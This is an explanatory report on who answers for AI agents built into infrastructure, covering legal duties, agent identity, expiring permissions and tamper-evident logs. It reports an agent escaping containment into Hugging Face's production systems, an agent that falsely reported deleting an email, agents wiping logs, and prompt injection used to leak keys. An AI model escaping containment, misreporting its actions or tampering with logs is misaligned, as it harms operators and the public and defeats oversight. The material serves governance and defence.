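# Accountability for autonomous software agents built into infrastructure

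## What an embedded agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person deciding each step. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent can itself send an email, change a database record or issue a command. An embedded agent is one that an organisation has connected to its working systems, so that other software, staff or the public depend on what it does. Embedding matters most in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as electricity, water, transport, payments, telecoms and hospitals, whose failure would endanger life or halt essential services.

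Pumps, signals and circuit breakers have followed programmed rules for decades, and an engineer who wants to know why a conventional controller opened a valve can usually read the rule. There is no such rule for an agent, whose actions come from a model that one company trained, inside software that another company may have built, using data and permissions that a third company supplied. Accountability means that once an agent is in use, somebody must still answer for it, be able to control it and pay for the harm it does.

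### From trigger to changed setting

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which lists the parts of an agent. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and returns text but cannot act on other systems by itself. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, feeds it text, reads the reply and performs any action the reply requests. The designer writes standing instructions that set goals and limits, and defines triggers, the conditions on which the agent starts work. Tools are the programs the agent can call, such as a database search or an interface to a pump controller. Memory holds notes from earlier tasks. Credentials are the keys, tokens or certificates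 that let the agent enter a system and act there. Some agents also create sub-agents, which each take on part of the task.

In an invented example, Aldmoor Water runs an agent that manages night-time pressure, because high pressure at night, when few taps are open, bursts old pipes. At 02:10 the pressure at the outlet of a pumping station reaches 5.2 bar and the monitoring system raises an alarm, which is the agent's trigger. The scaffolding then assembles a text for the model containing the alarm, the standing instructions (keep night pressure low, never go below 4.5 bar, get the duty engineer's approval before any change) and a note from memory that a lower setting resolved two similar alarms last week.

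The model first requests the last day's flow and pressure readings, which the scaffolding fetches with a read-only credential. The model then has a sub-agent search the maintenance system for open works in the district. A crew has closed the second main that feeds the streets on the hill, but a clerk filed the job under the neighbouring district, so the sub-agent reports no open works. The model proposes 4.6 bar. The duty engineer's screen shows a single line with the new figure and the absence of open works, and the engineer approves it. The scaffolding uses a second credential, with write access, to send the new setting to the pump controller. The pump slows, and the agent stores a note in memory that the change succeeded.

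At six, people in the town get up and start using water. The top floor of a care home is 44 metres above the station. Pressure falls by about one bar for every ten metres of height, so only about 0.2 of the 4.6 bar at the outlet is left for the top-floor taps, and friction in the busy pipes takes that too. A resident who depends on a home dialysis machine therefore misses a treatment and goes to hospital. If the second main had been open, nobody would have noticed the change.

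Suppliers already offer something close to this arrangement. RLCore, a control-software company, launched RLTune at a water-industry conference in 2026. RLTune is a learning layer that works alongside a treatment plant's existing controls and keeps adjusting them. The launch is evidence that the product is for sale, but not of how many plants use it.

### The chain of parties

Five parties are involved in the changed setting at Aldmoor. The model developer trained the model. The agent vendor built the model into an agent and supplied it. The operator, here the utility, runs the agent in its own systems; EU law calls the operator the deployer. The employee who starts or approves a task acts for the operator but sees much less than the operator as a whole. The affected third party is a person or organisation harmed by the agent without having a contract with those who built or ran it. The care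 home pays a water bill and so has a contract with the utility, but the resident has no contract with anyone who built or ran the agent.

The six agencies divide their advice similarly, addressing secure design mainly to developers, testing and hardening to developers and vendors, and deployment and daily operation to vendors and operators. The division is less strict in practice because companies combine roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, drawing on public information and correspondence with the companies, and its case studies show how much the arrangements differ. OpenAI is both developer and vendor of its ChatGPT Agent: it trains the model, writes the scaffolding and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells agents called Breeze that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's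 customers define what each agent does by filling in templates, and an agent triggered by a change in the data can then run in the background without anyone's approval.

For products like HubSpot's, Staufer and colleagues describe the working agent as a joint product of vendor and customer, neither of whom fully controls, or can see, what the other contributed. The vendor cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Aldmoor's misfiled repair was a failure of this sort, since the vendor did not know how the utility's clerks file their jobs and the utility did not know that the sub-agent would search only one district.

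Almost all of the 30 agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one of these developers therefore affects many operators at once. Nine of the agents let the customer choose among models from different developers, which reduces this dependence but does not remove it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much control each party has depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, so all the text Aldmoor's agent sends to it leaves the utility. The supplier can change the model or switch it off, and an update can alter how the agent handles alarms even though nobody at the utility has changed anything. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. If Aldmoor runs one on its own machines, the developer sees none of the traffic and cannot switch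 off the copy.

| Party | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Receives the texts and replies, within what the contract lets it keep and read; can change or retire the model; can close the account | Sees nothing; can publish a new version, but cannot change or stop copies already downloaded |
| Agent vendor | Sees what its software reports back; can update the scaffolding or switch to another model; can end the service if it runs the agent itself | Sees what the operator lets the software report; can offer updates, which the operator may decline |
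| Operator | Sees its own systems and whatever record the vendor provides; can change instructions and limits; can cancel credentials; cannot hold the model at a fixed version unless the supplier allows it | Can also record every input and output, keep the version fixed, retrain the model or delete it |
| Employee | Sees a summary on a screen; can refuse, or set the pump by hand | The same |
| Affected third party | Sees only the effect; can change and switch off nothing | The same |

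Open-weight models give the operator more power and more work. If researchers discover a dangerous fault in a hosted model, its developer can repair it for every customer at once. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that each operator installs it. Mixed cases are common enough to cause confusion, because a vendor or cloud company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it. The operator then has, in practice, a hosted model that the company running the servers can switch off but the original developer cannot.

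Whichever kind of model it uses, the utility has one control of its own, which is to cancel the credential that lets the agent write to the pump controller. After that, the model's proposals have no effect. Controls that come with the product are less certain. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products and none for four that run autonomously, and on some business platforms the customer can only stop all agents together. Switching off the model also doesn't reverse changes it has already made. At Aldmoor, the pump controller would stay set to 4.6 bar until a person or another system sent it a new value.

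### Explaining, intervening, paying

Accountability for an embedded agent breaks down into three questions, and it helps to keep them apart because the answers often name different parties.

Somebody has to explain what the agent read, what it did and why to the people with a right to ask. At Aldmoor, the utility has the maintenance record and the pump log, the vendor knows how the sub-agent searches, and with a hosted model only the developer can examine the model itself. The six agencies describe the same difficulty in a scenario where several agents approve payments together: the decision is spread over many small steps, the logs are fragmented, and it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the mistake. Utilities seem poorly prepared to give such an explanation. An expert interviewed by Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* said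 most of them would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system "read, what it did and why".

The party who can intervene is the one able to stop the agent or correct its action in time to matter. Formally, this was the duty engineer, whose approval the instructions required. But the engineer had only one line of text to go on, which was wrong, and had no reason to doubt it. Some products lack even this approval step. Six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied can start a task in response to an event, such as a new email or a changed database entry, and finish it without any human involvement.

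Someone has to pay for the resident's losses, and if no one else does, the resident will. Being able to prevent the harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for owing compensation. The engineer who pressed the button is the easiest person to identify and probably the least able to pay. There may also be harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

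### How far agents have entered infrastructure

There is little evidence on how many agents now work in infrastructure, and much of it does not separate agents from other kinds of AI. The six agencies open their guidance by stating that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they name no systems there and give no count. They also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which fits poorly with their opening statement that agents support mission-critical capabilities.

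Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the broadest recent claim in *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they have struggled with since. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time, and they argue that reversing course becomes harder with delay. Their claims concern AI in general, including programs that forecast tomorrow's demand as well as agents that change settings.

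Most of the uses that reporters name involve forecasting. Wilden lists maintenance prioritisation and demand forecasting at electric utilities, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. In all of these, except perhaps customer service, a person normally reads the output and then decides. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* adds real-time load management and, more recently, decision-support tools made of several agents. These tools also leave the final decision to staff.

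Cyber defence is the area where AI is most likely to be acting on its own already. In a 2026 survey of critical-infrastructure organisations by the security firm Bridewell, 36% used AI to automate incident response, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. That could mean an agent that cuts a suspect machine off the network, or something much simpler. Such figures can be much lower when the question is stricter. According to Nozomi Networks and BlastWave's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of survey respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI to secure industrial control systems, but only 7.9% had deployed it for multiple uses. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which sponsored the survey, both sell security products for such systems.

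The two available estimates of agent use contradict each other. In a survey by S&P Global, a data and research company, 27% of energy and utility companies described agentic AI as fully integrated across the organisation, and respondents expected 38% within twelve months. A contributor to the trade site Energy Central wrote in an opinion post in February that use of agents within utilities was "virtually non-existent" and that most companies were stuck in pilots. The writer gave no count. But survey respondents reported less full integration of rules-based AI (24%) and pattern recognition (23%) than of agents, although both techniques are much older. Some respondents probably counted an office assistant with a few automatic functions as an agent. Neither estimate shows that agents control equipment at more than a handful of utilities.

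Industry announcements fit the lower estimate better. PJM, which operates the largest power grid in the United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its own work in October 2026 (Khan 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The US Department of Energy is funding the development of tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). In water, the supplier Xylem was still building its agents for operators when it issued *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* (Water Online). An industry alliance plans a handbook for January 2027, whose stated questions include where agents have worked and where utilities should avoid them (Water Online, *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*). Charlotte Water in North Carolina has written an AI framework with its employees,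 but the Water Online commentary *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* treats the framework as not yet tested in operation.

Low numbers of agents today are less reassuring because nobody is counting them. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their operational systems; Lee heads Dragos, a firm that sells such monitoring. New York's utility regulator began an official count on 17 September 2026, when it opened an audit of AI use at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities must report twice a year, with the first filings due within 60 days, on how they use AI and what kind of model they use. The kinds are classical machine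 learning and generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Either kind could advise an engineer or change a setting itself, so a utility could answer in full without revealing how many agents it has.

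## Naming who is responsible before an agent goes live

An operator can settle who is responsible for an agent before it starts work, when nobody yet has anything to lose by accepting that responsibility. After an accident, each party can point to something another party did. Philosophers and social scientists have offered several explanations of how responsibility then disappears or falls on the wrong person.

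### Why responsibility goes missing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harmful result, each person's part can be too small, or too reasonable, for that person to be blamed for the whole. Nissenbaum's main case was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, managers, the manufacturer and hospital staff all contributed to the accidents. At Aldmoor Water, the contributors were the clerk who misfiled the repair, the vendor's designers, whoever chose the 4.5 bar limit, and the engineer who approved the change.

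Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know roughly what it will do. Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that keeps learning in use can do neither, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause. Most current agents do not fit this description exactly, because their models stay fixed between updates, but they are still hard to predict. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn that an agent can act differently when given identical instructions. Aldmoor's agent also stores notes that influence its later decisions.

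In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that the people nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even though they had little control over it. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. A few famous accidents can show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. Aldmoor's duty engineer is an obvious candidate for misplaced blame.

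### The choices behind the agent

A common reply is that people made every decision that mattered. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, applies this reply to a July 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed each step. But OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, weakened the model's tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore rejects the description that the model "went rogue", because the agent was still pursuing the objective it had been given. Amazon similarly attributed a cloud outage involving its coding agent Kiro to misconfigured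 access.

The incident is an easy case for this reply because OpenAI had asked for break-ins, though not for that one. Nobody at Aldmoor asked for anything dangerous, but several people's choices led to the resident's missed dialysis. The vendor's designers limited the search, a manager let the agent write to the pump controller, somebody designed a one-line approval screen, and somebody set the lower limit at 4.5 bar. On Matthias's account the missed dialysis still looks like a responsibility gap, because neither the utility nor the vendor knew enough about the other's part to foresee it. Yet 4.5 bar by itself leaves almost no pressure for taps 44 metres up, so the limit was safe only while the second main was open. A network engineer could have worked that out beforehand, but nobody had the task of writing it down.

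The remaining gap is narrower. No one could have predicted this exact sequence, and it would be unfair to blame any one of these people for the whole outcome. But it is fair to ask each of them to answer for their own choice, provided someone recorded who made it. The model will also fail in ways that no reasonable test would have revealed. An operator may find no one to blame for those failures, but it can decide in advance who accepts the risk.

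DeBardeleben adds a reason to name who is responsible before an agent goes live. Engineers have a reason to take care before acting because they know a reckless decision could end their careers. An agent has no career, and any penalty falls on the people around it, usually after it has acted. DeBardeleben largely agrees with the objection that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable either and that regulating the firm is enough, but argues that the firm's liability has to lead to limits and reviews before the agent acts, since otherwise it matters mainly in the investigation afterwards.

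### A named owner and a written scope

An operator cannot assign owners to agents it does not know about. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists about companies' growing use of agents. Nearly all wanted to start with a register of which agents exist, who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI and so benefits from demand for such registers, but the need for a list is hard to dispute.

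The owner should be one named person who can stop the agent without asking permission. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that even in highly automated software work, people keep three things: authority over what the system is supposed to do, accountability, and the power to halt it as a last resort. An owner needs all three. Aldmoor's duty engineer could refuse a change but could not alter the 4.5 bar limit or the approval screen, so naming the engineer as owner would only formalise the crumple zone. The head of network operations would be a better choice, with the duty engineer authorised to stop the agent at night.

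The arrangement fails most simply when the owner leaves. According to Elsayed and Jones, agents usually run with the access rights of the employee who created them. If that employee's account stays open, the agent keeps running with nobody responsible, but if the IT department closes the account, the agent may stop halfway through a task. Operators can avoid both problems by adding agents to the checklist for departing staff and pausing any agent that no successor has accepted. The six agencies also recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running and denying access to any that are not listed.

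An agent may also have an owner in name only. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart does not show that anyone knows how to stop a particular agent at 02:10. Better evidence would be a record, dated before launch, in which the owner accepts the role, and a log of an exercise in which the owner or a deputy stopped the agent and staff ran the pumps without it.

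The written scope sets out what the owner answers for. It lists the agent's tasks, the settings it may change and by how much, the actions that need approval, and the conditions that must hold. Aldmoor's scope would have stated that 4.5 bar is safe only with both mains open, and an engineer could then have built a check on the second main into the pump controls. The six agencies advise operators to spell out what an agent must not do, and to grade its actions by likely harm and by how easily staff can reverse them. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Automatic safeguards that block policy violations also depend on someone having written the policy. In Elsayed and Jones's survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 80.2% rated such safeguards as critical or highly critical.

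Scopes tend to grow without anyone deciding that they should. In a hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can use it to alter contracts and approve payments. The slow growth is believable because another team's decision to rely on the agent would not have seemed to need the owner's signature. The scope should therefore also list who depends on the agent, and any team that wants to connect to it should have to ask the owner.

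### Dividing duties with the vendor and reviewing changes

The vendor and operator need a written list assigning each remaining duty to one named party. It should cover who tests the agent on the operator's data, who announces changes, who keeps which records and who answers calls at night. The duties most easily forgotten concern how the two organisations' systems work together. At Aldmoor, the vendor should have disclosed which records the sub-agent searches, the utility should have disclosed how its clerks file repairs, and one of them should have tested the sub-agent on repairs filed that way. If each assumes the other has run this test, both can truthfully report that their own part works, although neither has tested the combination.

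Bringing in a second supplier to check the first may help less than it seems. Ghanem sets out the reason with a standard model from software engineering. Let *b* be the probability that one system makes a certain kind of error in a given situation, and *t* the probability that the checking system misses it. Averaged over all situations, the share of errors that get past both is:

P(escape) = mean(*b*) × mean(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*)

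The covariance is positive when both systems tend to fail in the same situations. If each fails in one situation out of ten, an error gets through in one situation out of a hundred when their failures are unrelated, but in one out of ten when they always coincide. Two products may share blind spots if they run on the same model or read the same records, even if they come from different vendors. A second agent consulting Aldmoor's maintenance system would also have found no open works in the district, whereas a telephone call to the repair crew would have been a much more independent check. Ghanem's wider claim that AI systems with shared origins fail together when they build, defend and test software is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it directly across all three roles.

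The owner's signature covers the agent as it was on the day of signing. A new model, tool or permission can change the agent's behaviour as much as replacing the agent would, so each should trigger a review. The vendor announces the change, the operator reruns a fixed set of test cases that includes past mistakes, and the owner either signs again or refuses the change. The six agencies recommend starting with narrow access and widening it in stages, which lets the owner schedule a review at each stage.

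The supplier of a hosted model may change it without telling the operator, in which case nobody reviews the change. An owner who receives an update every week may start to sign by habit. Some important changes involve no new model, tool or permission. At Aldmoor, for example, the agent had stored notes that lower settings worked, and a crew had closed a main. A review at fixed intervals would catch some of these changes. An auditor could look in the log for changes that the owner delayed or refused. If the owner approved every change within minutes, they were probably not reviewing them properly.

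### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is usually the agent vendor, but a utility that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

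The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, prepare technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, they must also put their name on the system or its documentation. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who cannot stop the agent would hardly have the necessary authority. But Article 26 does not oblige the deployer to appoint a single owner or write its own scope.

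An operator can become a provider without intending to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If Aldmoor bought an office assistant and gave it control of safety-critical pumps, the utility would take on all the provider's duties. The vendor would then have to supply documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. However, the vendor does not have this duty if it has clearly specified, for instance in a sentence in the terms of sale, that nobody is to turn the product into a high-risk system, and the utility could then be responsible for an agent that it cannot examine.

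Article 25 also obliges the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model developer, to agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work with open-weight models, which a vendor can download without contacting the developer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, introduced fines for breaching these duties to share information.

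### Which infrastructure agents are high-risk

According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the high-risk category for infrastructure covers safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Payment systems and hospitals are not on this list, though other parts of the Act may apply to them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once to fall within it.

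The most difficult condition is that the system must be a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, this means a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers health and safety. The provider decides the intended purpose. Systems used solely for efficiency, automation or optimisation unrelated to safety do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Aldmoor's vendor could describe its agent as a tool for reducing burst pipes, but the missed dialysis is a good argument against treating it as only that. However, recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, describes safety components as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without, so a vendor could argue that an agent running the pumps is ordinary control equipment. The agent is probably high-risk, but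 a court would have to decide.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of which systems are in scope, but they do not settle every case. Systems that adjust traffic lights or sense pressure in water networks are in scope, while demand forecasting, predictive maintenance and outage warnings to a control centre are not. Anomaly detection in grid data is in scope when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not when it only gives a human operator something to check. In a real control room, these could be the same program. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance, while acknowledging that a wrong forecast can affect grid stability.

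These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the new definition. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk category, and the draft treats complex and agentic systems as a whole. As a result, another firm, Cuatrecasas, explains, the Act's exemptions for minor tasks do not cover part of a larger system if the system's joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Under this approach, Aldmoor's vendor would struggle to present the sub-agent as a harmless search tool. Whatever an operator concludes, it should record its reasoning before launch. The IAPP finds that few teams have done so.

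Even a high-risk infrastructure agent gets less outside scrutiny than readers might expect from the label. The vendor assesses its own compliance, because only biometric systems in this part of the Act can currently need an outside certifier. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that infrastructure is also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment that many other deployers must complete before first use.

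### Dates and voluntary guidance

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. AI in machinery, which can include pumps, now comes under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules do not require any utility to name an overseer for an agent that controls its network.

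Many agents will remain exempt after that. The duties apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. A vendor that has lawfully supplied one copy by then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption suits a lift, whose design can stay the same for years, but it is unclear whether a new hosted model or an extra tool counts as a significant change to an agent, and vendors have a reason to argue that it does not.

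Outside the EU, the closest match to the assignment procedure is a voluntary framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. Organisations that follow it limit an agent's powers before launch, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users. They also divide responsibilities within the organisation and with outside suppliers, and decide in advance when a person must approve an action.

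The six agencies are briefer. They tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but they do not say who should hold the risk. They also state that their guidance is not legal advice. Either document could still have legal effect indirectly, if a regulator writes it into a licence or a court deciding on compensation uses it to judge whether an operator took reasonable care.

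| Rules | Binding? | What they require or recommend before launch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure safety components | Yes | Provider assesses compliance; deployer assigns oversight to competent people with authority | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in products under EU safety law | Yes | Similar duties, with assessment under the product's own rules | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
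| EU AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Yes | Providers and deployers take measures to support it | Apply now |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Limit the agent's powers; divide responsibilities; fix approval points | Available since January 2026 |
| Six-agency guidance | No | Define legal accountability and risk ownership in policies | Available since May 2026 |

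## Giving each agent an identity, limited permissions and a log

A named owner can answer for an agent only if somebody can show which actions the agent took. Most computer systems record the account that made a change, which was enough while each account belonged to one person or one fixed program. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly hand their own credentials to agents. The record then shows the person's name whether the person or the agent acted.

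To tie an action to an owner, an operator needs to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a register of those identities that matches the agents actually running. Credentials must expire quickly, every grant of authority to a sub-agent must leave a record, and agents must be unable to alter the log.

### An identity that other systems can check

Any program on the network could call itself Aldmoor's pressure agent, so the agent needs a cryptographic identity, which relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and signs each request with it. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The utility issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this agent, and the pump controls refuse requests without one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies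 recommend that both ends of each connection identify themselves this way, which also protects the agent from a fake maintenance system.

The model never needs to see the private key, so a separate program should hold it and do the signing. Otherwise, an attacker who hides instructions in an email may get the model to repeat the key, as it may repeat anything in its working text. A valid signature does not show what code produced it, so the six agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator can usually attest only its own scaffolding, so its log should also record the model version that the supplier reports.

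In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for a task. A fixed identity lets an investigator follow Aldmoor's agent over months, while a temporary one separates Tuesday night's run from Wednesday's. The utility can do both by giving the agent one permanent identifier and a new run number each time an alarm triggers it.

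The register can be used to control access once it lists each agent's public key and owner. Every night, a program can compare the keys that connected to Aldmoor's systems that day with the register and block any that have no entry. A registered agent that has been inactive for a month may have been forgotten and still have access. An auditor can test all this by starting a harmless unregistered agent and timing how long it takes to be refused access.

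### Permissions that expire

Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. Many agents instead get a static API key, a software password that works until somebody cancels it. NIST says such a key does not prove who is using it, typically gives broad access to a service, and is often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copied Aldmoor's key could change the pump settings until somebody noticed.

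With short-lived credentials, the scaffolding proves the agent's identity to an authorisation server at 02:10, and the server checks the written scope and issues a token. The token might allow one change at this pumping station, to a value between 4.5 and 5.5 bar, and expire at 02:20. The utility can also tie the token to the agent's private key, so that a stolen copy would not work even before the token expires. The six agencies want systems to check authorisation at every request, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that a system made at start-up and never rechecked.

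When access expires quickly, agents depend on the authorisation server to keep renewing it. If the server fails, every agent loses its access within minutes. Losing an office assistant this way would be a nuisance, but Aldmoor would need simpler automatic controls ready to take over the pumps.

Deciding what access a task needs is often harder than enforcing the decision. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at launch. The decision may be easier for infrastructure than for office work, since a pump has few settings. But a permitted action can still be wrong. The change to 4.6 bar, for example, would have passed every check described so far.

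Sub-agents need a rule of their own. If *P* stands for a set of permissions, then:

*P*(sub-agent) ⊆ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

A sub-agent may do something only if its creator may do it and its own task requires it. Its credential should also expire no later than its creator's. Aldmoor's sub-agent had to search maintenance records, so it should have been able to read them and do nothing else. The authorisation server issues this narrower token and records who granted what to whom, and until when. The six agencies call the result a grant chain. They would also forbid agents to change their own privileges.

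The token should list every agent and person in the chain of delegation. The maintenance system can then record that the search sub-agent acted for the pressure agent, which acted for the head of network operations. If the token listed only the head of network operations, that person would appear to have searched the repair records personally at 2:10 a.m.

### A log outside the agent's reach

The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore advise operators to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person's approval for any request to delete a log. Agents can still add new entries through a separate logging service, as long as it gives them no way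 to edit or remove old ones.

That leaves the people who run the logging service. To expose tampering by them, the service can give each record *r* a fingerprint *h* that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes completely if the text changes at all. Anyone who edits an old record must therefore recalculate every later fingerprint. An administrator with full control could do that, so every hour the service should send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor.

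An unaltered log can still be false. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent that reported deleting a confidential email. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, because the agent had only wiped its local email set-up. An investigator therefore needs a record from the system that received the command as well as one from the agent. At Aldmoor, the controller's record of 4.6 bar is better evidence than the agent's note that the change succeeded. The log should also include the model's stated reason for an action, since staff may have relied on it. However, the model generated that explanation too, and it may not reveal what produced the action.

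### One payment through three agents

In another invented example, Aldmoor's accounts department runs three agents. An invoice agent reads bills, a checking agent compares them with orders and supplier records, and a payment agent sends instructions to the bank. The finance manager owns all three. A fraudster emails a bill that looks like a real contractor's but gives a different bank account.

| Time | Agent | Authority from the finance manager | What it read | What it did | Confirmation |
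|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Invoice agent | Enter bills | Email 5512 | Entered a bill for £18,400, payable to account 3307 | Accounts system |
| 09:14:09 | Invoice agent | Update supplier records | Email 5512 | Changed the contractor's account from 8821 to 3307 | Supplier database, now version 9 |
| 09:15:30 | Checking agent | Approve bills up to £20,000 | Order 771; supplier database, version 9 | Approved the bill | Accounts system |
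| 09:15:41 | Payment agent | Pay approved bills | Approval of 09:15:30 | Sent £18,400 to account 3307 | Bank |

Each entry also includes the agent's signature, the versions of its model and instructions, and a number that links all four entries to the same payment.

Two weeks later the real contractor asks for its money, and an investigator reads the log from the last entry back. The payment agent paid a bill that the checking agent had approved. The checking agent found that the bill matched the supplier database, but it was reading version 9, which the invoice agent had created 81 seconds earlier from the same fraudulent email, so in effect it compared the email with itself. The finance manager has to explain why the invoice agent could change bank details when it had no need to. Without the version number in the log, the investigator would have seen only that the bill matched the records.

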